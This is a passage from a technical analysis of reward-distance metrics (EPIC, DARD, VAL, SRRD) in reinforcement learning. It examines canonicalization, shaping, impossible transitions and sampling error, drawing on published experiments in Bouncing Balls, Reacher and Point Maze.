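So Feasibility's EPIC distance of 642 in Bouncing Balls measures leftover shaping rather than disagreement about impossible transitions. The distance would have been close to 0 if Feasibility had returned the unshaped ground truth on possible transitions and the same noise on impossible ones. In Reacher, Feasibility's EPIC distance is well above its Pearson distance, probably because canonicalization changes the ground truth but leaves Feasibility almost unchanged.

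DARD gives Feasibility a distance of 0 in both tasks. This is correct for a fixed environment, but it is puzzling because DARD's last term uses the reward for going from S′, a successor of s, to S″, a successor of s′, and many of those transitions are impossible. In Bouncing Balls, an action is an acceleration of up to 5 in each of two directions. Suppose the original transition used action a, and the model reached S′ with action a₁ and S″ with action a₂. Ignoring collisions, getting from S′ to S″ in one step requires an acceleration of a + a₂ − a₁. With random actions, this is within the limits in both directions only four times in nine. Even then, it matches the action in the formula, a₂, only if a₁ equals a.

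A strict Feasibility reward would thus return noise for nearly all the transitions in the last term. The noise would average to roughly zero, so the last term would cancel none of the shaping, leaving γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γE[Φ(S′)] in the canonicalized reward. S′ and S″ are on average about as far apart as s and s′, so this remainder is roughly γ times the original shaping. The experiments used γ = 0.95, so nearly all the shaping would have remained and the distance would have been large.

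A distance of 0 therefore implies that Feasibility returned the shaped reward on the last term's transitions. The feasibility test may have had a generous tolerance, or the code may have treated every transition that DARD requested as feasible. It is unclear from the paper which happened. Either way, the result shows that DARD removes shaping when a reward is reliable within a step or two of real data, but it doesn't show that DARD works when its last term is noisy.

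### Training a network on EPIC's own samples

The comparison between Regress and Regress OOD gives the clearest evidence that the choice of training transitions causes EPIC's errors. Both networks learn the same target by the same method, but Regress is trained on real transitions and Regress OOD on shuffled ones. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained with the two networks perform about equally well, with returns of 12.0 and 11.9. Under random coverage, however, EPIC gives a distance of 690 for Regress and 14.4 for Regress OOD.

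Shuffling exposed the Regress OOD network to more varied examples, which might also have made it a better reward in general, but the other columns suggest that any such benefit was small. Both networks have a plain Pearson distance of 642, the same as Shaped, so both fit their target closely on real steps. Their DARD distances, 28.4 and 12.3, differ by only 16.1, compared with 676 under EPIC.

A distance of 690 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, so an evaluator who relied on EPIC would conclude that Regress was almost unrelated to the ground truth. This distance is also larger than the 642 obtained without canonicalization. The network's errors on jumps probably act as a false potential, in addition to the shaping that EPIC fails to remove.

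This problem is unusually severe in Bouncing Balls, where the networks' inputs include squared differences in the other balls' positions. The Reacher networks receive the unmodified start state, action and next state, which is closer to normal practice. The problem still occurs in Reacher without specially chosen inputs, but the gap under random coverage is much smaller, at 182 against 27.3.

Training on shuffled transitions is rarely a practical remedy. Wulfe and colleagues could label impossible transitions because they had a formula for the target reward, but a person can't easily say what reward a robot should get for teleporting across a room.

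### How well the distances separate a good reward from a bad one

Only the Reacher experiment tests whether a distance can be used to identify a reward that fails. Policies trained on Regress have an average return of 82.3, and those trained on Pref only 32.8. Wulfe and colleagues point out that EPIC wrongly gives Pref the smaller distance.

Under random coverage, EPIC's distances (± standard error) are 182 ± 10.8 for Regress and 165 ± 3.9 for Pref. If the errors are independent, the difference of 17 has a standard error of 11.5, so the reversal is only about 1.5 standard errors. Under expert coverage, it is 0.6 standard errors. The evidence shows that EPIC fails to separate the two rewards, but it is too weak to show that EPIC systematically ranks the worse one as better.

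DARD ranks Regress and Pref in the right order under both random and expert coverage. Under random coverage, its distances are 49.7 ± 2.1 for Regress and 63.5 ± 2.0 for Pref, a gap of nearly five standard errors. Under expert coverage, the gap is 3.6 standard errors. The plain Pearson distance also ranks them correctly under expert coverage, with 112 for Regress and 136 for Pref, a gap of more than four standard errors. The Pearson distance doesn't remove shaping, but this does less harm under expert coverage because shaping contributes much less to the distance there than under random coverage.

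DARD can rank learned rewards correctly without predicting which will fail. DARD distances of 49.7 and 63.5 correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992 with the ground truth. An evaluator who saw only Pref's correlation of 0.992 would expect Pref to train a good policy. Pref's distance rises to 251 under expert coverage, where most states are near the target. Its faults may lie mainly near the target, where a random policy seldom goes.

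The scale of DARD's distances also depends on the coverage distribution. Switching from random to expert coverage roughly halves Pref's distance in Bouncing Balls but quadruples it in Reacher. The ranking of the learned rewards stays the same in both tasks, which supports Wulfe and colleagues' claim that DARD is informative under different coverage distributions. But distances are only comparable within one column. Regress OOD's distance under expert coverage (130) is about twice Pref's under random coverage (63.5), yet its return is higher (80.4 versus 32.8).

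EPIC ranks rewards better in Bouncing Balls. It gives Pref a slightly larger distance than Regress under both distributions, by two to three standard errors, and Pref does train slightly worse policies. The problem is that its distance for Regress is about 48 times its distance for an equally useful reward.

DARD also has the training-data problem. In Reacher, its distance under random coverage is 49.7 for Regress and 30.9 for Regress OOD, although policies trained on the two rewards perform equally well. Wulfe and colleagues attribute this gap to the slightly unrealistic transitions in DARD's last term.

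### Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model

These DARD results used hand-built models to predict the next states. In Reacher the model was the simulator itself, and in Bouncing Balls it was a rule that every ball keeps its velocity, which ignores the small random accelerations of the other balls. Someone evaluating a real robot would usually have to learn the model from data, so Wulfe and colleagues repeated the measurements with neural networks trained on transitions from the random policy. The table lists the distance with the hand-built model first, then the distance with the learned model.

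| Task and coverage | Regress OOD | Regress | Pref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, random | 12.3, 12.3 | 28.4, 29.0 | 110, 108 |
| Bouncing Balls, expert | 9.63, 9.55 | 12.7, 12.6 | 60.0, 58.9 |
| Reacher, random | 30.9, 29.6 | 49.7, 46.6 | 63.5, 63.4 |
| Reacher, expert | 130, 100 | 184, 143 | 251, 210 |

In the first three rows, the learned model makes almost no difference. Wulfe and colleagues give three reasons. The states have few dimensions, so an accurate model is easy to learn. DARD only predicts one step ahead from each state, so errors don't build up as they would over a long simulated trajectory. And in most of these cases, a small error in the predicted state hardly changes the reward.

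The last reason does not hold for Reacher under expert coverage. The expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, so the reward depends mostly on whether the tip is just inside or just outside the distance that earns the bonus. An error of a few millimetres in the predicted position can change whether the tip earns it. Wulfe and colleagues examined the 200 transitions on which the two models' canonicalized rewards differed most. On average, the learned model put the tip too far from the target, often clearly outside the bonus region.

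They trace this to training the model to minimize the squared error of its predictions. Very small distances contribute almost nothing to that error, so training did little to make them accurate. When the predicted states are further out, a learned reward is easier to get right because those states are no longer close to the edge of the region. The distance for Regress therefore fell from 184 to 143, making the reward look better than it was.

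This kind of model error can hide a difference between rewards, and it is hard to notice. Wulfe and colleagues report that the learned model's predictions for Reacher overlap almost perfectly with the true next states, apart from some fast movements. Even so, using the model changed the distance by more than a fifth. The order of the rewards did not change, and Pref remained nearly six standard errors further away than Regress under both coverage distributions.

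### A test on 128 random rewards

Most of the rewards in these experiments are fairly close to the ground truth. To cover a wider range, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 reward functions for Reacher by putting random weights on the three parts of its ground-truth reward. The weights on the distance and action penalties ranged from 0 to 1. The weight on the goal bonus ranged from −1 to 1, so about half the rewards punished the arm for reaching the target. They trained a policy on each reward and compared the policy's ground-truth return with the reward's DARD distance.

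Small distances went with high returns under both coverage distributions. Much of this pattern comes from the sign of the weight on the goal bonus, which strongly affects both distance and return. When the weight is negative, the policy learns to avoid the target and its return falls sharply. Telling a bonus from a punishment is much easier than telling Regress from Pref.

Some rewards are exceptions because they have a small distance but train policies with low returns. These mostly combine a large goal bonus with a very small penalty for distance from the target, so the arm gets little guidance until it finds the target. Based on earlier experiments, Wulfe and colleagues expect longer training to raise these returns. If so, the small distances are accurate, and the low returns reflect too little training rather than poor rewards.

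Other rewards, with a large goal bonus and almost no penalty for large actions, have a large distance under random coverage but train good policies. A policy trained on such a reward moves the arm quickly to the target, incurring a large penalty under the ground truth for a few steps, and then keeps it still and collects the bonus. A random policy constantly takes large actions, so the missing penalty adds heavily to the distance under random coverage. The expert mostly takes small actions near the target, so these rewards no longer have a large distance under expert coverage.

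Because all 128 rewards are formulas, they have no unreliable values on impossible transitions. The test supports DARD's use on a wide range of rewards, but it gives no evidence on whether DARD is better than EPIC.

### Smooth rewards and the failure on Point Maze

DARD did badly in Point Maze, a task from Gleave and colleagues' EPIC experiments. Wulfe and colleagues trained a reward there by regression on the ground truth, this time without shaping. They then repeated the experiment with five times as much time between consecutive states.

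| Time step | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | Return, ground truth | Return, Regress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 195 | 480 | 14.8 | 34.2 | −4.73 | −8.02 |
| Five times longer | 16.3 | 47.5 | 6.34 | 25.4 | −2.10 | −2.59 |

With the original time step, DARD's distances are 13 and 14 times EPIC's. The distance of 480 under expert coverage corresponds to a correlation of only 0.54. Policies trained on the learned reward did somewhat worse than those trained on the ground truth, but their return of −8.02 is still far better than the returns of about −30 that Gleave and colleagues found for bad rewards in this maze.

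Wulfe and colleagues attribute this to DARD's local comparison. When the reward is smooth, such as a penalty for distance from a goal, and the steps are short, DARD's subtraction leaves little except the network's errors.

A simple example shows the size of the effect. An agent moves along a line from −1 to 1, and its reward for each step is the position it arrives at. Each step is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the coverage distribution is uniform along the line, γ = 1, and the calculation ignores the ends of the line. EPIC's canonicalization subtracts only a constant, so the canonicalized reward is still the arrival position, with a standard deviation of 0.58. DARD subtracts the average position the agent could have reached, which is its starting position. This leaves the step itself as the canonicalized reward, with a standard deviation of 0.058.

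Now suppose the canonicalized learned reward equals the correct one plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If σ is the standard deviation of the correct canonicalized reward and τ that of the noise, the correlation is

σ/√(σ² + τ²),

and for small noise the distance is about τ/(2σ).

| Longest step | DARD distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

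The noise is the same for both methods, but DARD keeps only the differences between neighbouring transitions, which leaves it with a tenth of EPIC's variation. Its distance is therefore about ten times as large as EPIC's. Making the steps five times longer cuts that ratio to two. The ratio fell similarly in Point Maze, from 13 to 2.6 under random coverage and from 14 to 1.9 under expert coverage. This supports the explanation, although the longer time step also changed the task and the learned reward.

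DARD's distance of 0.17 overstates the harm in this model. An agent trained on the noisy reward would still head for the right-hand end, because completing the journey can raise its reward by up to 2 per step and the noise is only 0.02. At worst it might settle slightly short of the end. DARD compares the small differences between neighbouring steps one step at a time, but those differences add up over a journey.

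Errors that change gradually along the line increase DARD's distance less than independent noise does, because DARD subtracts most of the error along with most of the reward. If we replace the independent noise with a single smooth wave along the whole line, with the same standard deviation of 0.02, DARD's distance is about 0.03, while EPIC's stays at 0.017. A network whose errors fluctuate over short distances will therefore have a much larger DARD distance than one whose errors are just as large but smooth.

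Point Maze also suits EPIC. Its ground-truth reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state, so the learned reward depends little on the next state either. The impossible transitions EPIC uses therefore do little harm. There was also hardly any shaping to remove. The plain Pearson distances, 6.59 and 32.1 with the original time step, are smaller than EPIC's. This experiment shows a weakness of DARD, but it isn't a fair general comparison of the two methods.

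The same reservation applies to Reacher, but in the other direction. Wulfe and colleagues added the goal bonus and lengthened the time step from 2 simulator steps to 5 so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards. They advise using DARD only where this holds in at least part of the environment. A bonus for reaching a goal can be enough, but many robot-control tasks combine short time steps with a smooth reward.

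Noise matters more when both rewards are learned. Wulfe and colleagues suggest using reward distances to check a retrained reward against the previous version, or to compare the rewards from several learning methods with one fitted to a small set of human labels. In the model above, two networks with independent errors of 0.02 would be 0.23 apart under DARD and 0.024 apart under EPIC, although both learned the same target equally well. An evaluator can guard against this by training the same reward twice with different random seeds and measuring the distance between the two copies. A distance between two versions means little unless it is clearly larger than the distance between the copies.

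## Estimation error in continuous state spaces

On a small grid, an evaluator can compute EPIC and DARD exactly by summing over every state and action. In a continuous space the sums become integrals, which rarely have a closed form when the reward is a neural network, so the evaluator has to estimate them from samples.

### EPIC's sampling algorithm

Gleave and colleagues estimate EPIC in four steps.

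1. Draw N_V transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution D.
2. Draw N_M pairs (x, u), with the state x from D_S and the action u from D_A.
3. For each state y at the start or end of a transition, estimate m(y), the average reward for leaving y, as m̂(y) = (1/N_M) Σ R(y, u, x), where the sum runs over all N_M pairs.
4. Compute R(s, a, s′) + γm̂(s′) − m̂(s) for every transition and both rewards, and take the Pearson distance between the two lists of numbers.

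The algorithm leaves out the constant last term of EPIC's formula. According to Gleave and colleagues, it requires N_V × N_M reward queries. With their usual 32,768 samples in each batch, this comes to 1.07 billion queries per reward, but only 65,536 steps in the environment.

### Why every transition should share one batch

The average m̂ is an estimate of m. It is also what EPIC would compute if the sampled pairs made up all of D_S and D_A, except that each sampled state comes with one particular action, whereas EPIC draws states and actions independently. Shaping still cancels, because the cancellation only requires using the same pairs for every starting state.

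To check this, let Φ̄ be the average potential of the sampled states x. Shaping a reward with Φ changes m̂(y) by γΦ̄ − Φ(y), so the canonicalized reward changes by

[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[γΦ̄ − Φ(s′)] − [γΦ̄ − Φ(s)] = −γ(1 − γ)Φ̄.

This is the same number for every transition, so it doesn't affect the Pearson distance. Equivalent rewards therefore get a distance of 0 at any sample size, even with a single pair. In PointMass, Gleave and colleagues' estimates for equivalent rewards were below 0.001. In PointMaze, the estimated distance between the ground-truth reward and itself was 0.00004 to 0.00006, probably because of rounding. The distance contains a square root, so an error of 7 × 10⁻⁹ in the correlation produces a distance of 0.00006.

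For rewards that aren't equivalent, sampling error in m̂ has the same effect as a small change in the state distribution. With the reward −(x′ − x)² in the 10-metre corridor, moving the mean of D_S from 5 to 9 metres added 8x to the potential. The mean of a uniform sample of 4,096 states is typically about 0.045 metres from 5, which adds or subtracts about 0.09x. With 32,768 states, the change is about 0.03x.

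Drawing new pairs for each transition prevents one unlucky batch from affecting every transition, but it also makes Φ̄ vary between transitions, so shaping no longer cancels. Suppose the corridor reward is 1 for arriving in the last metre and 0 elsewhere, and the shaping potential is the robot's position. Arrival positions and D_S are uniform, γ = 0.9, and each average uses 100 pairs.

| How the evaluator draws the pairs | Estimated distance between the reward and its shaped version |
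|---|---|
| One batch for all transitions | 0 |
| A new batch for each transition | 0.04 |
| Separate new batches for s and s′ | 0.40 |

In the second row, including the last term of EPIC's formula, computed from the same batch, would bring the distance back to 0. In the third row, the last term can't cancel the remainder, γ²Φ̄₁ − γΦ̄₂, because Φ̄₁ and Φ̄₂ come from different batches. Larger batches reduce the distance only slowly, and it is still about 0.06 with 10,000 pairs in each batch.

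Nyanhongo and colleagues also try an estimator that averages, for each state, over the recorded transitions that start there. This estimator doesn't need rewards that the data don't define, but it averages over a separate set of end states for each state, so some shaping can remain.

### Time and precision on PointMass

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five hand-written PointMass rewards on one workstation. ERC compares the returns of whole episodes, and NPEC searches for the nearest equivalent reward. The researchers estimated the policy training time from one training run.

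| Method | Time in seconds | Repetitions | Widest 95% interval | Average 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 | 3 | 0.023 | 0.0086 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 6,738 | 30 | 0.0056 | 0.0023 |
| ERC | 1,376 | – | 0.016 | 0.0053 |
| NPEC | 29,769 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.066 |
| Training policies | 14,745 | 3 | – | – |

The 17-second run is precise enough to distinguish a distance of 0.1 from one of 0.2, which is often all an evaluator needs. The full run takes about 400 times as long and shrinks the widest interval to about a quarter of its width.

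These intervals are for the average over the repetitions. A single run with 32,768 samples would have an interval about √30 times as wide, or roughly 0.03 in the worst case. The figure for the quick run is also optimistic. Gleave and colleagues compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the repetitions and recording how much their average changes. With three repetitions, the interval just runs from the smallest estimate to the largest, and three independent estimates enclose the median of their distribution only 75% of the time.

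For independent, normally distributed rewards, the standard error that the correlation step contributes to a distance d is approximately

d(1 − d²)/√N_V.

With 32,768 transitions, a small distance therefore has a relative error of about 0.6%, and halving the error takes four times as many transitions. The widest PointMass interval is nearly four times as wide as this formula predicts, probably because the rewards are far from normally distributed and steps within one episode are similar.

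We can't tell from PointMass how large N_M needs to be, because its rewards are sums of separate functions of s, a and s′. For such rewards, sampling error in m̂ only adds a constant. A single pair would have given the same distances as 32,768, so most of the billion queries were unnecessary here. All the uncertainty in the table comes from the choice of the N_V transitions.

A learned reward may need many more pairs, because s and s′ can interact in it. To check whether N_M is large enough, an evaluator can keep the N_V transitions fixed, draw a second batch of pairs, and recompute the distance. If the distance changes noticeably, N_M is too small.

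### Rewards that few samples contain

Many tasks pay a reward only at the goal. If a fraction p of the sampled transitions pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, the average of N samples has a relative standard error of

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

At p = 0.001, this is 49% with 4,096 samples, which contain about four paying transitions, and 17% with 32,768, which contain about 33.

Such an error in m̂ cancels if arriving at the goal gives the same reward from every starting state, but it acts as a false potential if the reward is available from only some starting states.

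The correlation step has no such protection. The Mirage reward, which differs from the ground truth only near one rarely visited state, has a 95% interval of ±108% under random coverage, while the intervals for the four learned rewards are all under ±1%. Mirage's average distance (multiplied by 1,000) is 17, with an interval from 3.5 to 35. Bootstrapping would give an interval from about 4 to 34 if 4 of the 30 repetitions had sampled the mirage region and the other 26 had missed it, so the true pattern was probably similar. Under the mixture of random and expert actions, which reaches the region more often, the interval shrinks to ±4%.

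More repetitions would not necessarily correct the average. For example, a bonus of ten standard deviations that applies to one transition in 100,000 gives a distance of 16 (again times 1,000), by the approximation used earlier for Mirage. A sample of 32,768 transitions gives 0 if it misses the bonus and 28 if it contains it once. The average over many such samples settles at about 8, half the true value, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of affected transitions. Pooling 30 samples and computing one distance from them gives about 16.

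If every reward in a sample is zero, the distance may be undefined, because a list of zeros has no variance and its correlation with anything is therefore undefined. Wulfe and colleagues encountered this in Bouncing Balls, where small samples from the random policy often contained only zero rewards. When one transition in 1,000 has a nonzero reward, a sample of 1,000 transitions contains only zeros 37% of the time. Discarding those samples would bias the result toward samples in which nonzero rewards are unusually common.

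For their study of sample sizes, Wulfe and colleagues switched to the expert policy, which reaches the goal more often. This makes the distance computable, but it also changes D and therefore which distance they are estimating. Someone who knows where the reward lies could instead sample that region more heavily and give its transitions less weight in the correlation. This works for the goal of a hand-written reward, but not for a fault at an unknown location in a learned reward.

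The problem is worse in high-dimensional spaces. A region that spans a tenth of the range in each dimension holds 1% of a uniform distribution in two dimensions, but only 0.0001% in six. A batch of 32,768 states would contain about 328 from the region in two dimensions and usually none in six. The Lipschitz assumption behind the continuous regret bound limits how narrow a tall spike in the reward can be, but a sample can still miss a spike that satisfies the assumption.

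### DARD's estimator and its grid of actions

DARD needs separate averages for every transition. For each of N_V transitions (s, a, s′), Wulfe and colleagues choose N_A actions and use the transition model to predict N_T next states per action, first from s and then from s′. Let x′ᵢ be the predictions from s and x″ₖ those from s′, with uᵢ and uₖ the actions that led to them. The estimate is

R(s, a, s′) + γ·mean R(s′, uₖ, x″ₖ) − mean R(s, uᵢ, x′ᵢ) − γ·mean R(x′ᵢ, uₖ, x″ₖ),

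where the last mean runs over every combination of an x′ᵢ with an x″ₖ. Shaping cancels exactly, although each transition has its own samples, because the last mean reuses the next states from the first two.

The combinations make the computation proportional to N_V N_A² N_T². Both tasks used 100,000 transitions and one next state per action, since the models were deterministic. Bouncing Balls used 64 actions (an 8 × 8 grid of accelerations), and Reacher used 16. The last term takes about 410 million reward queries in Bouncing Balls and 26 million in Reacher, fewer than the billion for EPIC. DARD also needs predictions from the transition model, 12.8 million in Bouncing Balls.

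The low count depends on both tasks having only two action dimensions. With eight values per dimension, the grid grows as follows.

| Action dimensions | Actions in the grid | Queries in the last term, per transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 69 billion |

Wulfe and colleagues note that using fewer samples for the last term would reduce computation. For example, pairing each x′ᵢ with a single x″ₖ would reduce the last term from 4,096 queries to 64 in Bouncing Balls. Shaping still cancels if every next state appears exactly once. The grid would still be too large for a robot with six motors.

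Random actions avoid this growth, because their error falls as 1/√N_A however many dimensions there are. Their errors also average out over repetitions, whereas a grid gives the same error each time. Suppose actions are uniform between −1 and 1 and the evaluator wants the average squared action, which is 1/3. An estimate from eight random actions is typically off by 32%, in either direction. A grid of eight evenly spaced values that includes both endpoints always gives 0.43, which is 29% too high. Placing the eight values at the midpoints of eight equal intervals reduces the error to 1.6%.

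This bias is harmless if the penalty for an action is the same in every state, because it then only adds a constant. It matters more for a small goal region. If the region covers 5% of the positions the agent can reach along a line, an eight-value grid puts either one point in it or none, so the estimated chance of reaching it is 12.5% or 0. If the learned reward's region is slightly displaced from the true reward's region, a grid point can fall inside one and just outside the other. Repeating the calculation on the same transitions reproduces the error, so the results agree perfectly.

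### Which distance varies less between samples

Wulfe and colleagues measured how much EPIC and DARD depend on the sample drawn. For each sample size, they drew 100 datasets from a much larger one, computed each reward's EPIC and DARD distances from the ground truth on every dataset, and found the 95% interval for the mean. They used expert coverage in Bouncing Balls and random coverage in Reacher. The rewards were three copies of the ground truth with increasing amounts of noise, plus the two regression networks from their main experiments, Regress (trained on real transitions) and Regress OOD (trained on shuffled ones).

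| Reward | Narrower interval |
|---|---|
| Ground truth plus noise | Neither, the widths are similar |
| Regress | DARD |
| Regress OOD | EPIC |

The result for the noisy copies is unsurprising, because noise largely averages out. Most of the remaining noise comes from the original transition and is the same for both methods. DARD averages over fewer values, but with 16 actions this adds only about 12% to the noise variance.

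The difference between the two networks comes from their training data. Regress's outputs for EPIC's jumps vary widely, so m̂ depends heavily on which jumps the sample includes. Its outputs for the transitions that DARD uses are more consistent. Regress OOD was trained on jumps, so EPIC's extra transitions work like a larger dataset. Which method is more precise therefore depends on how the reward was trained.

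The intervals in this study are for the mean over 100 datasets. The expected range for a single dataset of the same size is about ten times as wide.

### Narrow intervals around misleading distances

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate would change with another sample from the same distribution. It doesn't show whether the distribution was a good choice or whether the quantity is worth estimating. In PointMass, the ERC distance between two equivalent rewards is 0.56, with an interval at most 0.016 wide. The correct distance is 0. The ERC distance is larger because the agent starts in random positions, so shaping changes the returns that ERC compares.

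EPIC's intervals can be just as misleading. The table shows the distance of the PointMaze regression reward from the ground truth, multiplied by 1,000, under four of Gleave and colleagues' coverage distributions.

| Coverage distribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Random policy | 35.5 to 36.1 |
| Random policy's states and actions, shuffled | 127 to 129 |
| Independent draws of every component | 398 to 398 |
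| Small square away from the goal | 705 to 706 |

Every interval is narrow, and no two overlap. More samples would narrow them further but would not help the evaluator decide which distribution is relevant to the task.

In Reacher under expert coverage, the DARD distance had a standard error of 2.8 with the learned transition model and 11.5 with the simulator. The version with the learned model was nevertheless less accurate, and it made Regress look better than it was.

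Wulfe and colleagues' standard errors also include variation from retraining the networks, but retraining can't reveal an error that every network shares. EPIC's distance of 690 for Regress in Bouncing Balls was misleading, yet its standard error was only 2.

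## Later tests in random decision processes and on logged data

The experiments described so far compared a few rewards in a few tasks, and it was often unclear whether a policy did badly because of its reward or because its training failed. Skalse and colleagues avoided both problems by generating small random environments, in which a computer can calculate the optimal policies directly. They measured how closely various distances track regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards.

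Each environment has 32 states and four actions, with γ = 0.95. The dynamics depend on a number drawn from a standard normal distribution for every triple (s, a, s′). A transition is practically impossible if its number is below 1. This rules out about 84% of transitions and leaves an action with about five possible next states on average.

The rewards are also independent normal draws, one for each triple. The researchers then randomly made a reward sparse, rescaled it, shifted it or added potential shaping, with fixed probabilities. Two random rewards are almost always unrelated, so to get close pairs as well as distant ones, the researchers also moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the result of each step.

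To measure regret, they computed the best and worst policies for both rewards and simulated 32 episodes, one from each state. For each reward, they calculated the return lost by following the other reward's best policy and divided it by the gap between the best and worst returns. They then averaged the two results. Regret therefore runs from about 0 to 1.

### How closely each distance tracks regret

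Skalse and colleagues tried 223 measures, most of which combine a canonicalization, a way of scaling the canonicalized reward, and a way of measuring the difference. The table shows the correlation with regret when the same norm is used for both scaling and measuring. The L2 norm uses squared values, as the Pearson distance does, and the L1 norm uses absolute values. The weighted norms weight each transition by its probability under the dynamics, so impossible transitions don't count.

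| Canonicalization | L2 | Weighted L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

VALPotential shapes the reward with the potential V, the expected return of a policy that acts at random. VAL also averages the shaped reward over the next states that the dynamics allow.

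Switching from the L2 norm to the weighted L2 norm is nearly the same as changing the coverage distribution D. The unweighted norm corresponds to a uniform D over all triples, and the weighted norm to a D with uniform states and actions and next states drawn from the dynamics. Switching to the weighted norm raises EPIC's correlation with regret by 0.045 and DARD's by 0.049. Replacing EPIC with DARD raises it by 0.004 under the unweighted norm and 0.008 under the weighted one, which may be noise. In these environments, leaving impossible transitions out of D helped far more than using the dynamics to canonicalize the rewards. The weighted norm is also closer to how Wulfe and colleagues use DARD, since they apply it to transitions from real policies.

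The weights make no difference to VAL because its canonicalized reward is the same for every next state. VAL's lead over EPIC shrinks from 0.078 to 0.033 once the weights remove impossible transitions. Part of the remaining lead comes from averaging over next states, which discards differences that no policy can exploit. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible next state, so averaging would not change the rewards of possible transitions.

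If EPIC scales rewards with the weighted L2 norm but measures the difference between them with the unweighted one, its correlation with regret falls to 0.224. DARD's falls to 0.178 with the same mix of norms. A reward that is large mainly on impossible transitions has a small weighted norm, so dividing by it probably produces a few very large distances.

### Exact rewards and learned rewards

This experiment tests the formulas without neural networks or failed training. DARD used the true dynamics, and every reward had a definite value on every triple. The experiment therefore shows how well each distance can work under good conditions, but it leaves out the problem that motivated DARD.

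Impossible transitions are unusually informative here because the test uses 16 steps between one reward and another. A reward that is a quarter of the way between the two on possible transitions is also a quarter of the way on impossible ones, so a distance that mostly reflects impossible transitions can still track regret. With a learned reward, such a distance may not track regret, as happened with EPIC in Bouncing Balls.

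The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the state distribution D_S. Skalse and colleagues kept it uniform, and their random rewards would probably have hidden the effect of changing it. Before shaping, EPIC's average for each state covers 128 independent values, so the standard deviation of these averages across states is only about 9% of the rewards' standard deviation. With any other broad D_S, the averages would vary almost as little. Most practical rewards have more structure, such as a penalty that grows with distance, and their averages can vary a lot between states.

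In a second experiment, the researchers estimated VAL distances between hand-written rewards in Reacher. These distances range from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

| Reward compared with the ground truth | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Ground truth plus random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| Ground truth plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the ground truth | 1.71 |

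The distances are in the right order, but the one in the top row should be 0 and the one in the bottom row should be 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to summing absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain why the bottom distance is too small. Independent errors in the two canonicalized rewards would explain both problems, because they move every correlation toward zero. A likely source of these errors is the neural network that estimates V, since any error in V means some shaping isn't removed. EPIC avoids this problem if all transitions share one batch of samples.

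### Rewards that exist only for recorded transitions

All the methods so far assume that an evaluator can get the reward of any transition, which may be impossible with logged data. A hospital's records, for example, might include an outcome for each treatment a patient received but nothing about other treatments, leaving the rewards of those unrecorded transitions undefined.

Nyanhongo and colleagues study what happens to EPIC and DARD in this case. In a log, the states where transitions start and the states where they end usually have different distributions. For instance, a goal state that ends the episode appears only at the end of a transition. Missing transitions distort EPIC distances because a different set is missing for each starting state. The difference in distributions alone doesn't affect the distances if all the rewards are available.

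Their version of EPIC's estimator adds up the rewards it can find but divides by the number it expected to find, so a missing reward counts as zero. Suppose the log contains a fraction u of the transitions that EPIC needs from s′ and a fraction v of those it needs from s. If Φ̄ is the average potential of the sampled next states, the shaping left in the canonicalized reward is, apart from a constant,

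γ(1 − u)Φ(s′) − (1 − v)Φ(s) + (γ²u − γv)Φ̄.

With complete data, u and v are 1 and only a constant remains. On a 20 × 20 grid where the agent moves one cell at a time, u and v are at most 0.01, so nearly all of the shaping remains.

The researchers illustrate this with an example that has eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. The unshaped reward is always 1, and the random potentials lie between −20 and 20. After complete canonicalization, the reward they examine should be 0 for any potential. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 when every transition was recorded, 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

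DARD suffers less because most of its averages use transitions that start at s or s′ and end at recorded successors. The exception is its last term, which needs rewards for going from S′ (successors of s) to S″ (successors of s′). If only a fraction w of those are in the log, the leftover shaping is

(1 − w)(γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γE[Φ(S′)]).

Nyanhongo and colleagues tried an alternative estimator that averages only over recorded transitions. With it, EPIC has the same expression as DARD with w = 0. The alternative was generally more accurate than the original estimator when data were sparse, but this advantage disappeared as more transitions became available.

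### SRRD's formula

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which takes its averages from the structure of the log. It canonicalizes a reward as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the successors of s′, and S₂ contains the non-terminal successors of s. S₃ contains every state where a recorded transition starts, and S₄ contains every state where one ends. S₅ and S₆ contain the successors of the states in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The SRRD distance between two rewards is the Pearson distance between their canonicalized forms.

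The table tracks the potentials through the formula, starting with the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that shaping adds to the original reward. Each potential stands for its average.

| Term | Potential it cancels | Potential it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| γR(s′, A, S₁) | γΦ(s′) | γ²Φ(S₁) |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | −Φ(s) | −γΦ(S₂) |
| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | none | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) |
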